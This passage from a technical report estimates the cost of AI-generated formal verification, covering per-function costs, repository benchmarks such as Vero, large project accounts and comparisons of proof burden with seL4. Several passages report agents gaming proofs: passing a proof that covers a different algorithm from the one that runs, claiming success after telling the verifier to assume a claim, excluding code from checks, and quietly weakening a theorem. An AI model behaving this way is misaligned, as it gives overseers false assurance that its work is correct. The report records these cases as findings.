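The length of an existing human proof is a better measure, because the model's failures cannot affect it. Bayazıt and colleagues used the number of tactics in the human proof to compare 187 theorems about Haskell's basic library with 579 from Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, one attempt at each theorem with no error feedback.

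Success rates fell as the human proofs got longer, although the models proved some theorems whose human proofs had more than 20 tactics. The highest success rate was 52% on the Haskell theorems and 31% on Verdi. Differences in proof length probably explain part of this gap, since proofs of 20 or more tactics make up 5% of the Haskell set and 26% of Verdi.

Some of the successes on long Verdi proofs may come from memorisation, because the models reproduced the original proofs exactly. A long human proof also does not always mean that a theorem is hard. One Verdi theorem has a human proof of 29 tactics, but o4-mini proved it in four by applying an equivalent theorem that appeared just before it in the file.

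Adding the earlier part of the file to the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate by 22 percentage points on Verdi proofs of 20 to 24 tactics, but by less than 6 points on proofs of 25 or more.

There is less evidence for Lean. Yao, for example, reports pass rates and token use by problem set but not by proof length. The AlgoVeri benchmark allows an indirect comparison because it states the same 77 algorithmic problems in three languages with matching specifications. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites published results for Gemini 3 Flash of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

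The problems are the same size in all three languages, but Lean generally requires the model to write more of the proof. The low Lean score of 7.8% is therefore consistent with the idea that the amount of proof text affects difficulty more than program size does, but it is not strong evidence because models have also seen different amounts of each language in training. Goedel-Code-Prover, which searches for proofs hierarchically, solved 62.3% of the same Lean tasks, so 7.8% is not a limit on what models can do in Lean.

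In the VeriContest experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 used Verus to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. For the strongest models, proof length may therefore no longer predict failure on problems of this size. Longer proofs may still take more compute, even if the model eventually completes nearly all of them.

### Cost per function and file length

None of these experiments includes a fitted curve of tokens or dollars against program or proof length. The best data for a rough estimate come from Yang and colleagues, who report average sizes and costs for each group of VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, which the table combines. File length covers the function and everything it depends on. The last column divides Claude Opus 4.5's average cost per task by its pass rate.

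| Project | Lines in file | Lines of human proof | Sonnet 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.5 cost per verified function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, logic library | 84 | 9 | 100% | 100% | $1.86 |
| Node replication | 99 | 25 | 100% | 100% | $2.21 |
| Vest, data parser | 99 | 14 | 100% | 100% | $1.88 |
| Memory allocator | 138 | 49 | 90% | 94% | $5.88 |
| IronKV, key-value store | 414 | 40 | 84% | 96% | $10.19 |
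| Persistent storage | 546 | 30 | 78% | 97% | $9.40 |
| NRKernel, page table | 1,190 | 44 | 74% | 91% | $24.51 |
| Atmosphere, operating system | 1,302 | 60 | 83% | 93% | $16.77 |
| Anvil, Kubernetes controller | 4,016 | 75 | 37% | 83% | $39.60 |

The proof lengths here cover only the annotations in the target function, not the statements of helper lemmas.

A straight line through these nine costs on logarithmic scales gives the following formula, where L is the number of lines in the file:

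cost per verified function ≈ $0.065 × L^0.8

Doubling the length of the file therefore raises the cost by about 70%. The formula is least accurate for the memory allocator, where it predicts about $3.35 and the actual cost was $5.88.

This is the compute cost of proving one function in a file of L lines, not a whole program of that length. Most of the file is definitions and specifications that the model reads but does not have to prove, which may be why the cost rises more slowly than file length.

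Compute cost rises faster with the length of the human proof, with an exponent of about 1.4 instead of 0.8. The 1.4 estimate is much less certain, because nine averages are too few to rule out an exponent of 1, which would make cost proportional to proof length.

The projects differ in more than size. NRKernel costs more per function than Atmosphere, even though its files and proofs are shorter. NRKernel hides many definitions from other modules, so proofs in those modules must rely on lemmas about the definitions. Sonnet 4.5 often kept trying to see the hidden definitions when the lemmas were enough.

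Across individual tasks, Yang and colleagues found correlations of −0.27 to −0.50 between file length and success for four models. File length therefore accounts for 7% to 25% of the variation in success (the square of the correlation). It is useful for flagging that a whole project may be difficult, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model will prove a particular function.

### Proving twenty functions separately

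Total compute could grow in proportion to program size if each function has its own specification. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check one function at a time, using only the specifications of the functions it calls. In the tasks Yang and colleagues built, Verus checked only the target function and assumed that all the other functions in the file met their specifications.

Suppose a program has n functions, an attempt at one function costs a, and each attempt has an independent probability p of success. If a failed function can be retried without touching the others, the expected cost of proving them all is:

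n × a / p

Doubling the number of functions then doubles the cost, as long as a and p stay the same.

Suppose a program has 20 functions and each attempt to prove one has an independent 95% chance of success. The probability that all 20 proofs succeed on the first try is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Redoing all 20 proofs after each failure would take an average of 2.8 rounds, or 56 proof attempts. Retrying only the functions that fail would take an average of about 21 attempts. One retry of each failed function would be enough to finish the program 95% of the time.

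The difference grows quickly with the number of functions:

| Functions | Chance that all succeed at once | Proof attempts, restarting everything | Proof attempts, retrying failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 60% | 17 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 36% | 56 | 21 |
| 50 | 8% | 650 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16,900 | 105 |

A harness can get the same benefit with all the functions in one file if it keeps those that have already passed verification and prompts the model to repair only the rest.

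Real failures are less independent than this. When Yang and colleagues reran Sonnet 4.5 on tasks it had failed in three of the harder projects, it solved only about 10% of them. They also ran o4-mini three times on the same 100 tasks. Each run solved about 40%, and together they solved 56%, compared with the roughly 78% expected if the attempts were independent.

In the 20-function example, about one function fails on the first attempt. If each retry has only a 10% chance of success, that function needs ten retries on average, and the total rises from 21 attempts to 30. The actual total could be higher, because a function that still fails after several retries is probably harder than the average failure.

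Switching models may work better than retrying. Opus 4.5 failed on 52 of the 849 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, but other combinations of model and agent solved 15 of those. No combination solved the other 37, so a large project will probably need human help with some functions.

Failures can also cost far more than successes. Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 failing to prove one function in the Kubernetes controller, as much as it spent on about 37 average tasks. A project with hundreds of functions is more likely to include a few like this, so it needs a spending limit for each function as well as a total budget.

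### Why cost can grow faster than the program

The proportional estimate assumes that proving a function takes the same amount of compute in a large program as in a small one. This is reasonable if each function depends on only a few others. In the Kubernetes controller, however, many proofs involve a description of the entire system, and the average file has 2,037 lines of specification.

If the file needed for each function grew in proportion to the whole program, the total cost would grow as n × n^0.8, or n^1.8, by the rough formula above. Doubling the program would multiply the cost by about 3.5. This estimate extrapolates from differences between projects, because Yang and colleagues did not measure a single project as it grew.

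Cost can grow faster with program size when helper lemmas are missing. With lemmas available, Opus 4.5's cost per verified function was about 21 times as high for the Kubernetes controller as for the Anvil logic library, although the controller's file was 48 times as long. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, the cost per verified function was about $1.50 for the library and about $233 for the controller, or roughly 155 times as much.

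The library proofs are short enough that the model hardly needed the lemmas. In the controller, it had to work out long chains of intermediate claims itself. These are only two projects, with very different kinds of proof, but they show that the same change can have almost no effect on small tasks and a large effect on big ones.

An invariant shared by several functions also adds work. In a ring buffer, for example, every function may rely on both position markers lying inside the array. If the proof of one function also needs the number of stored elements to stay below a limit, the developer can add that condition to the invariant. Every function that changes the buffer must then preserve the new condition, including functions whose proofs were already finished.

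In a bad case, each of 20 functions in turn requires a new condition, and the verifier has to recheck all the earlier functions each time, for a total of 190 rechecks. For n functions the total is n(n − 1)/2, which roughly quadruples when n doubles. Most rechecks take only verifier time, but if one in ten broke a proof, the model would have to repair 19 proofs in addition to writing the original 20. Choosing a good invariant at the start avoids most of this work, but finding one was the main difficulty for models working on the Kubernetes controller.

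Changing a definition can also break finished proofs, even if the program behaves the same way. A tactic such as `rewrite` looks for an expression of a particular form, so it can fail when the new definition produces a different but equivalent expression. More proofs can break when many of them use the definition directly. Having them use lemmas about its important properties instead can limit the damage, because then only the proofs of those lemmas need to change.

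*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) describes a way to test in Lean whether a proof still works after its program is rewritten. The researchers rewrite VERINA programs that have model-written proofs, keeping a new version only if Lean can prove that it gives the same result as the old one for every input. Lean then checks the original proof against the new code, with the specification unchanged.

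Developers could run the same test on their own code to estimate how many proofs a planned change would break. Repairing a broken proof may cost less than writing it did, but generating it again costs the full amount. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will spend tens or hundreds of dollars on a function every time they edit it.

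## Verifying whole libraries and repositories

The growth estimates in the previous section extrapolate from single functions. In 2026, researchers benchmarked agents on whole repositories, and several programmers described using agents to verify tens of thousands of lines. The benchmarks count every failure but require fairly little code. The programmers' projects are much larger, but each account covers one project that its author chose.

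### Vero's 43 repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 multi-module Lean repositories. On average, a repository has 17 functions to write and 63 specifications to prove. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications.

In one simple example, the repository manages bank accounts. A specification requires that when the program creates an account that does not already exist, its balance is 0. This involves three functions, which check whether an account exists, create one and look up a balance. The agent can write each function in many ways, but changing one can break proofs about the others.

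Thirteen repositories come from Dafny, Verus and Coq projects that already had specifications. Ye and colleagues used agents to help translate these into Lean. The other 30 come from Python libraries. For these, an agent drafted specifications in plain language from the documentation and tests, a person reviewed them, and an agent then wrote them in Lean. Preparing each repository took several hours to a few days of human work and about $60 of model use.

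Agents also helped find faults in the specifications. Each specification is a condition on the repository's complete set of functions, so an agent can try to prove that no set of functions could satisfy it. This and similar checks exposed 38 faults in nine repositories. For example, one specification for Base64, a way of encoding data as text, required the program to accept "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Before the main runs, Ye and colleagues corrected all the faults they had found.

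The table shows the results with a limit of 90 minutes per repository. In the proof-only version, the agent receives working code. The GPT models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code. Costs include failed attempts.

| Model and reasoning effort | Solved, code and proof | Specifications proved, code and proof | Cost per repository solved | Solved, proof only | Cost per repository solved |
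|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 | 87% | $106 | 25 | $119 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 | 60% | $248 | 10 | $228 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 | 65% | $464 | 6 | $182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 | 47% | $317 | 2 | $396 |

More than half of the spending behind these costs is estimated, so only the large differences in cost are reliable. The time limit stopped 223 of the 344 runs before the agents had recorded their usage, and Ye and colleagues estimated the cost of those runs from their length.

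When agents wrote both code and proofs, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort cost about three times as much as at medium effort but solved 25 more repositories, an extra cost of about $77 for each additional repository. Medium effort was cheaper per specification ($0.53 compared with $1.21) because it proved many of the easier specifications and rarely finished a repository.

The time limit probably held back the Claude models more than GPT-5.5. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 solved 25 of its 27 repositories within 45 minutes, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs when time ran out.

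These repositories are also smaller than the projects they come from, so Vero tests the writing of long, connected proofs more than of large programs. The original projects average about 2,900 lines of source code, but GPT-5.5's median answer at extra-high effort had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof.

### Why most specifications pass but many repositories fail

GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications and solved 63% of the repositories. Its failures were concentrated in the 16 repositories it did not finish, nine of which still had more than ten unproved specifications. If each of the 2,705 specifications had been equally likely to fail, independently of the others, GPT-5.5 would probably have solved at most one or two repositories, since most have dozens of specifications.

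Different models often failed on the same specifications. In a smart contract called `piggybank`, every model proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the other six, with or without reference code. Each of the 17 describes a single call to the contract, for example that inserting a negative amount fails. The other six describe every state the blockchain can reach, so the agent has to find an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls.

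Across both versions of the task, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort solved 33 different repositories. The other agents solved none that it had missed, so running several models did not help. No agent solved the remaining ten repositories, which accounted for 23% of total spending.

In the solved repositories, helper lemmas made up more than 70% of the typical proof, and nearly every solution reused at least one lemma across several specifications. Ye and colleagues also measured how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed in GPT-5.5's finished proofs. In the other runs where agents wrote their own code, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 51% of those that needed chains of four or more.

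Some repositories were easier to verify when the agents wrote the code themselves. One Python library uses the Hungarian algorithm to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and the reference version in Lean takes 409 lines. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove optimal. All three proved all 19 specifications, compared with 12 when they had to use the reference code. Their program would be far too slow for real use, as would many of AxDafny's solutions to competition problems.

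Models could also fail in new ways when they had to write the code themselves. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of the 127 specifications for Huffman coding, a compression method, when it was given reference code. When it had to write the code, it left three functions empty and scored zero because the repository did not compile.

Ye and colleagues also found a form of cheating that would be hard to detect by testing. During development, an agent had to write a program that finds the shortest path through a graph. For the proof, it defined the function as whatever answer the specification required, then told the compiler to run a separate, ordinary algorithm instead. The proof was valid but did not cover the algorithm that would run. The program still matched the reference on all 20,440 test graphs. The scoring program now rejects any solution that uses the Lean feature that made this possible.

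### Repository-level proofs in Verus

Existing Verus benchmarks take tasks from large repositories but do not require an agent to verify a whole repository. For one of them, VeruSAGE-Bench, Yang and colleagues ran each task in a container without any of the project's proofs, so that the agent could not copy them.

In *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, Zhong and Si (2025) built an earlier benchmark of this type, with 755 tasks from four Verus projects. Their simplest method has the model rewrite the whole file containing the target function. They also tested AutoVerus's methods of merging and repairing candidate proofs.

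*KVerus* (2026) describes a system that collects the code a proof depends on, searches the project for useful lemmas and repairs failed proofs. The system solved 51.0% of the tasks across several repository-level benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench, but the models and tasks may differ, so the gap does not measure the quality of the KVerus system.

KVerus also completed proofs in CortenMM, part of the Asterinas operating-system project. It verified 23 previously unproved functions and wrote 1,387 lines of proof code, or about 60 per function. This was 21% of CortenMM's proof code. Maintainers still have to review the generated proofs.

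### An algorithms textbook in Verus

*APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) gives the most detailed cost breakdown for a large project. A programmer working alone used AI agents to write a textbook's 121 parallel and sequential algorithms in Rust and then verify them in Verus. The verified version has 67,883 lines of executable code, 32,868 of specification and 42,251 of proof. Another 12,206 lines are ordinary Rust outside Verus.

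Verification took 1,123 hours of Milnes' time over 160 days, including learning Verus. The AI used for it cost an estimated $5,488. Milnes spent just under $7,000 on AI for the original Rust version and the verified one together, and split that total in proportion to the hours worked on each.

Milnes values a programmer's time at $375,000 a year, including overheads, which brings the total cost to about $245,000. AI accounts for about 2% of that. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, the total would be about $73,000, and AI would still account for less than 8%.

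The talk slides give two costs per 1,000 lines of proof, $6,305 and about $2,225. The lower figure divides the whole $245,000 by about 110,000 lines, which seem to include almost everything except executable code. The higher figure divides a smaller amount by about 26,000 lines. That is less than the number of proof lines alone, and the slides do not explain which lines these are.

The library also relies on unproved assumptions. Milnes wrote some axioms, for example about equality in generic types, and had to accept one class of functions without proof. The proofs do not cover running time. Milnes had Claude compare each function's running time with the textbook's, which exposed 16 faults in the parallel algorithms.

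### Another algorithms textbook in F*

A group at Microsoft Research works in F*, a programming language designed for writing proofs, and Pulse, an extension for programs with pointers and parallel threads. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write and verify about 50 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. The agents wrote more than 100,000 lines in about a month, with only plain-language instructions from Swamy.

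The agents produced the first 10,000 lines quickly. Most of the month went into improving what they had proved, and about 5,000 lines of specification still needed careful human review. Swamy doesn't report the dollar cost, the number of tokens used, or his total hours, saying only that he supervised the agents while doing other work.

The specifications vary in quality. For example, Kruskal's algorithm should find the lowest-weight set of edges that connects a graph, but the project's catalogue lists a weaker result, that the edges form a forest (a graph without cycles). An AI review produced the catalogue, so the entry may be wrong and reviewers need to check it. At first, Pulse also could not prove that loops terminate, so an accepted program could run forever. A colleague later added this check, and the agents extended their proofs.

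In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) describe how agents wrote verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code while working out its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The agents produced thousands of lines of checked code. The human expert described the problem, reviewed the specifications and occasionally supplied an important invariant. Ioannidis and colleagues call their account anecdotal. It is evidence of what an expert can achieve with agents, but it doesn't establish a success rate.

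Swamy and a colleague had first considered the textbook project in spring 2025 but set it aside because the models were not good enough. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the improvement to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available in coding agents.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

The largest obligation count comes from a project in SPARK, a subset of Ada that the solver-backed verifier GNATprove can analyse. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to write code for cryptography, secure network connections and a messaging client. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. A person had written one of the modules, a hash map with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations.

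An obligation in SPARK can be as small as showing that a single array access stays within bounds, so the number of obligations is a poor measure of how much a project proved. APAS-VERUS has only 5,674 by Verus' count, although it contains more code.

For most modules, the proof rules out only run-time errors, such as overflow and access outside an array. Philipp proved that some simpler parts, including the AES encryption family and several hash functions, compute the right result. None of the network protocols has a proof that it works correctly as a whole or is secure.

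The SSH module, which makes secure remote connections, derives its keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove accepted the code because no specification described the order. In a test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the opening exchange worked but the first encrypted message failed.

FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof and the official tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

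The agents also tried to avoid difficult proofs. While working on another encryption method, an agent reported success after using a command that makes GNATprove assume a claim without proving it. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent excluded parts of the code from verification. Philipp could not simply ban exclusions too, because some code, such as the code for network access, has to be excluded.

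Supervising the AI's work on three modules (FrodoKEM, SSH and ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant method) took about 16 hours, and the AI cost €150. Dividing these figures by the 77,700 lines would understate the time and cost per line, because those lines include many other modules. Philipp says the later modules took comparable effort but gives no total.

The claim that supervision took 20 to 40 times less time than verification by hand comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove that it has no run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours, which gives a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. An expert developer would probably have needed less than six weeks, so an experienced team could save less time.

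### Large proofs in Lean and Coq

The accounts of large Lean and Coq projects include how long the work took but not how much the tokens cost. According to Lean, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program can use a piece of data. The proof has 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls took two days.

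*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) presents detailed logs of the agent's work on the 7,800-line CertiRocq proof described earlier. The agent was active for 62.6 hours over five days. It made 6,538 tool calls, including 872 to compile proofs, and received 114 human prompts. Paraskevopoulou worked on other things at the same time and did not record the human hours. The only manual change to the proof was to two tactics near its end.

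The agent once got stuck on a claim about programs that run forever and weakened the theorem instead of reporting the problem. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when proving the final theorem. The line count is uncertain because Paraskevopoulou reports about 6,000 lines in the published abstract but 7,783 in the detailed table in the earlier version.

The logs don't include token counts, but the whole proof would have cost roughly $650 at list prices, with cached tokens at 50 cents per million. This estimate assumes that each tool call reread as much text as in the everyday coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, and that cached reading made up the same share of the cost.

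Later projects suggest this success was not unique. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou also describes turning a 45-page handwritten proof about a specification language for smart contracts into about 4,400 lines of machine-checked proof over a weekend. The agent found a small error in the handwritten proof.

### Cost per line of proof

The table summarises the single-project accounts. A dash means that the account gives no figure.

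| Project | Lines | AI spending | Time | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAS-VERUS, Verus | 155,208, including 75,119 of specification and proof | $5,488 | 160 days | 1,123 |
| Algorithms textbook, F* and Pulse | Over 100,000 | – | About a month | – |
| Security software, Ada/SPARK | 77,700 | €150 for three modules | – | 16 for the same three modules |
| Move borrow checker, Lean | 39,000 | – | 27 working days | – |
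| CertiRocq transformation, Coq | 7,783 | Subscription | Five days | – |

Only APAS-VERUS reports both the spending and the line count needed to calculate a cost per line. Its AI spending was about $73 per 1,000 lines of specification and proof. Including Milnes' time raises this to about $3,260, or to about $970 if that time is valued at $60 an hour. These figures treat the whole cost of the verified version as the cost of its specifications and proofs.

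Estimates of cost per line are rougher for Vero and CertiRocq. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $67 per Vero repository when it wrote both code and proof. Dividing this by its median of 1,077 proof lines gives about $62 per 1,000 lines. This is probably too high, because a few very long proofs would raise the average length above the median. One solution, for example, has 6,052 lines. For CertiRocq, the estimated total of $650 is about $84 per 1,000 lines.

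All three estimates, each for a different language, put the cost of AI alone between $60 and $90 per 1,000 lines, or 6 to 9 cents per line. The close agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain the spending is in each case. A few cents to 20 cents per line is a safer assumption for similar work.

Harder proofs can cost more. Opus 4.5 cost $14.50 per verified function on VeruSAGE-Bench, or about $270 per 1,000 lines of the original human proofs. The model's proofs may have been longer than the human ones, in which case it cost less per line it wrote.

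Measuring cost per line also makes an agent that writes unnecessary lines appear cheaper. Milnes found many correct but bloated proofs and built a tool that deletes one assertion or proof block at a time, keeping the deletion if Verus still accepts the program. Removing a single assertion saved 104 seconds of solver time on every run, but it slightly raised the cost per line even though the proof had improved.

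A better cost estimate starts with the specifications that a project needs. In Vero, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort cost about $1.21 for each specification it proved, but the $106 per completed repository is more relevant for a project that needs every specification proved. Human review adds to this and may cost more than the AI. Swamy estimated that about 5% of the lines in the F* project were specifications that needed review. Milnes, counting differently, puts the share of verified code that a person has to read at about 33%.

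### Abandoned projects

Programmers rarely write about verification projects they gave up on. Readers therefore can't calculate a success rate from the published projects, and the reported costs leave out most of the money spent on failures.

Let C be the average cost of a finished project, A the average cost of an abandoned one, and s the share of projects that people finish. The cost per finished project, including failures, is:

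C + A × (1 − s) / s

In Vero, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort solved the repository in 52 of its 86 runs across both versions of the task. The median cost was $43 for a solved repository and $53 for an unsolved one. If these medians are treated as rough averages, the cost per success is about $78 with failed runs included. Counting only the successful runs would give $43, little more than half as much.

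For the large projects, s and A are unknown, although some accounts mention failures. Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to finish a partial proof of about 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating similar failed attempts, and the successful proof started from scratch. Milnes ran 168 small experiments to test what Verus could do, and 61 of them reached its limits. Philipp reports completing every software module attempted, but describes three network modules, including SSH and messaging, as prototypes.

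The choice of projects also made success more likely. The textbooks explain each algorithm and often why it works, and CertiRocq already had a finished proof of a similar transformation. Verification experts led most of these projects and could often recognise when an agent was stuck or had proved the wrong thing. A company verifying an old, poorly documented program with an inexperienced team would probably spend more and be more likely to give up.

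Vero has a milder form of the same bias. Ye and colleagues chose repositories that they could translate into Lean at a moderate size, which excluded most concurrent software. They also left out some translated repositories that they could not bring to release standard.

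## Comparing the cost of a proof with the cost of the code

A development team has to compare the cost of the proof with the cost of writing the program to find out how much more verified code costs than ordinary tested code. A price of $14.50 per function, or a few cents per line of proof, is not enough on its own.

Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer and co-author of the FVAPPS benchmark, defines *verification burden* as the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it with minimal quality checks, such as passing basic tests. If a model uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. Cost can also be measured in dollars, tool calls or computing time, as long as the unit is the same for both the proof and the program. Dollars work best when a system combines models with different prices.

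### Measuring the ratio

Dougherty's recipe keeps the two costs apart by using separate runs:

1. Fix the model, its settings, the version of the proof tool and the available libraries.
2. Give an agent the specification and have it write working code that passes basic tests. Record the tokens, tool calls and time.
3. Give a proof agent the same specification, the finished code and the proof tools. Record the same costs, including all repairs.
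4. Divide the second cost by the first for each task, then report the median and the spread.

The median burden describes a typical program but can be a misleading basis for a budget. Suppose three programs each take 100 tokens to write, and their proofs take 200, 400 and 6,000. The median burden is 4, but the proofs together take 22 times as many tokens as the code. The burden also needs to include failed proofs. If half of all proof attempts fail, the burden in the first example is 20 instead of 10.

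Dougherty expects the burden to vary by a factor of about 3 to 10 between problems in the same application area, and by a factor of 10 to 100 between areas. These ranges are conjecture, since Dougherty had measured the ratio only on toy problems.

Writing the code and the proof in separate runs also changes the task, because the proof agent has to work with code that was not written to be easy to prove. Ye and colleagues found five Vero runs in which agents used a simpler algorithm than the reference. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code. However, writing the code did not help overall. Of the 172 agent-repository pairs, 13 succeeded only when the agent wrote the code and 17 only when it received the code.

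### Why few experiments report it

Most benchmarks can't provide the ratio of proof cost to code cost. DafnyBench supplies the code, so there is no cost of writing it to compare with the proof. In the vericoding benchmark, the model returns code and proof in the same answer, so Yao's $0.26 per verified program can't be divided between them. The CLEVER and VERINA experiments have separate stages for code and proof, but their published results don't give the tokens used in each. The first FVAPPS experiments also used separate loops, but Dougherty says the logs lack the information needed to calculate the ratio.

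Line counts are a rough substitute for compute cost. On Vero, GPT-5.5's median proof length was about 17 times its median code length, measured in lines. The code stopped growing by minute 30 of 90, and only the proof grew after that. The cost ratio could be quite different, because an agent may rewrite a line of proof many times before Lean accepts it.

In the APAS-VERUS textbook project, Milnes spent between 3.5 and 4 times as many hours on the verified version as on the original Rust version, including the time he spent learning Verus and rewriting code.

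No experiment from 2026 seems to have followed the full procedure, but *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing 500 reported bugs in Python projects, with and without a proof, using the same basic agent. For the proof, the agent modelled the changed code in Nagini, a solver-backed verifier for Python. In one version of the experiment, the agent wrote its own specification, and in another it received a correct one.

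An agent given a correct specification can also tell from it which functions need fixing, so the fair comparison is with an agent that was told where the fix belongs but did not have to prove anything. The table gives averages per task.

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only | 200,000 | 4,100 | 15.6 |
| Fix, own specification and proof | 438,000 | 8,400 | 26.2 |
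| **Extra cost divided by cost of fix** | **1.2** | **1.0** | **0.7** |
| Fix only, location given | 140,000 | 3,000 | 11.5 |
| Fix and proof, specification given | 354,000 | 7,000 | 21.0 |
| **Extra cost divided by cost of fix** | **1.5** | **1.3** | **0.8** |

The input counts include reread text, which is probably why the ratio is higher for input tokens than for steps.

These ratios are all low compared with Dougherty's example. The median fix adds only four lines, so the agent probably spends much of its effort finding the fault. The proof is also small, because it covers only the changed code and assumes that the functions this code calls behave as described. An agent writing a new program would have no fault to find and much more to prove.

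The proofs may also cover only part of the required behaviour. In a separate test, only 46% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote for Nagini passed an audit by other models, and most of the others failed because they were incomplete. Writing its own specification did not help the agent fix more bugs, but receiving a correct one raised the success rate from 85% to about 95%. The token counts do not include the work of preparing those correct specifications.

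Once the agent had a specification, requiring verification changed token use by less than 6%, and Ma and colleagues describe the requirement as almost free. But the agent was already using the verifier when verification was optional, so the comparison with a plain fix better shows how much compute the proof takes.

At the other extreme, Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, estimates a burden of about 100. Spiwack had an agent use Rocq to write and verify a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and the work usually used up a week's token allowance in under two days. Spiwack calls the figure a guess, since the subscription gave no breakdown of tokens. The project was much faster than writing the program and proof by hand, but Spiwack thinks writing only the program by hand would have been faster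 still.

### The human baseline from seL4

The best-known human comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Dougherty divides 20 person-years of proof work by 4 person-years of coding to get a burden of 5. The original records don't support the figure of 4 person-years, or counting all 20 as the effort for a single proof.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the development of the kernel at 2.2 person-years. Two person-years went into a Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing, and the other 0.2 went into the C version. The figure of 4 person-years comes from SLOCCount, which estimates development effort from the length of the code.

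The correctness proof took about 20.5 person-years. Of these, 9 went into reusable tools and libraries, 0.5 into formal models of the kernel, and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. The burden therefore depends on what the proof cost includes:

| Proof effort | Person-years | Divided by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reusable tools | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 2.7 |

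Dougherty's figure of 5 matches the second row only because both numbers behind it are about twice as large as that row's. The last row is a forecast that assumes a team would reuse the tools and methods. Most of the other figures are rough estimates rather than records of hours worked.

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a larger figure of about 25 person-years, but this includes design, documentation and coding as well as the proof.

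Even with exact records, the cost of the proof would be hard to separate completely from the cost of the code, because the kernel and proof teams worked in parallel and the proof led to hundreds of design changes. About half of the changes made in the proof's first stage fixed errors, and the rest made the proof easier. The second stage exposed another 144 defects in the C code. A comparison with an ordinary kernel should also include the cost of finding and fixing such defects in other ways, or of leaving them in.

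### One program, a changing program, or many programs

A high proof burden that arises once may matter less than a moderate one that recurs. Let C be the cost of writing a program, P the cost of proving it, and T the one-time cost of tools. If the program changes m times, let c be the average cost of writing a change and r the average cost of restoring the proof after each change. For a stream of new programs, let n be the number of programs.

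| Situation | Total cost | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| One program, proved once | T + C + P | (T + P) / C |
| One program with m changes | T + C + P + m(c + r) | Approaches r / c as m grows |
| n programs, each with its own proof | T + n(C + P) | Approaches P / C as n grows |

P and r should include failed attempts. The cost of tools matters most in the first case. In the other two it becomes a small part of the total, and custom proof automation can pay for itself if the programs are similar enough. If tools cost T and save s on each proof, they break even after T / s proofs. For example, if $10,000 of work on tools halves the cost of each proof, the tools break even after about 1,400 functions at an original cost of $14.50 per function, or after about 77,000 proofs at an original cost of 26 cents each.

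Agents could make small automatic solvers harder to design. Spiwack normally builds these solvers for cases that recur in a proof, but could not do so when verifying the SAT solver because the agent had written all the proofs and it was unclear what was slowing the agent down.

GPT-5.4's $0.26 per verified program in Lean gives an example of all three cases. With no spending on tools:

- One program costs $0.26.
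- If each change costs a fraction f of the original amount, a program with 100 changes costs 0.26 × (1 + 100f). That is $26.26 if the model starts again every time, and $2.86 if each change costs a tenth of the original.
- A stream of 10,000 verified programs costs $2,600.

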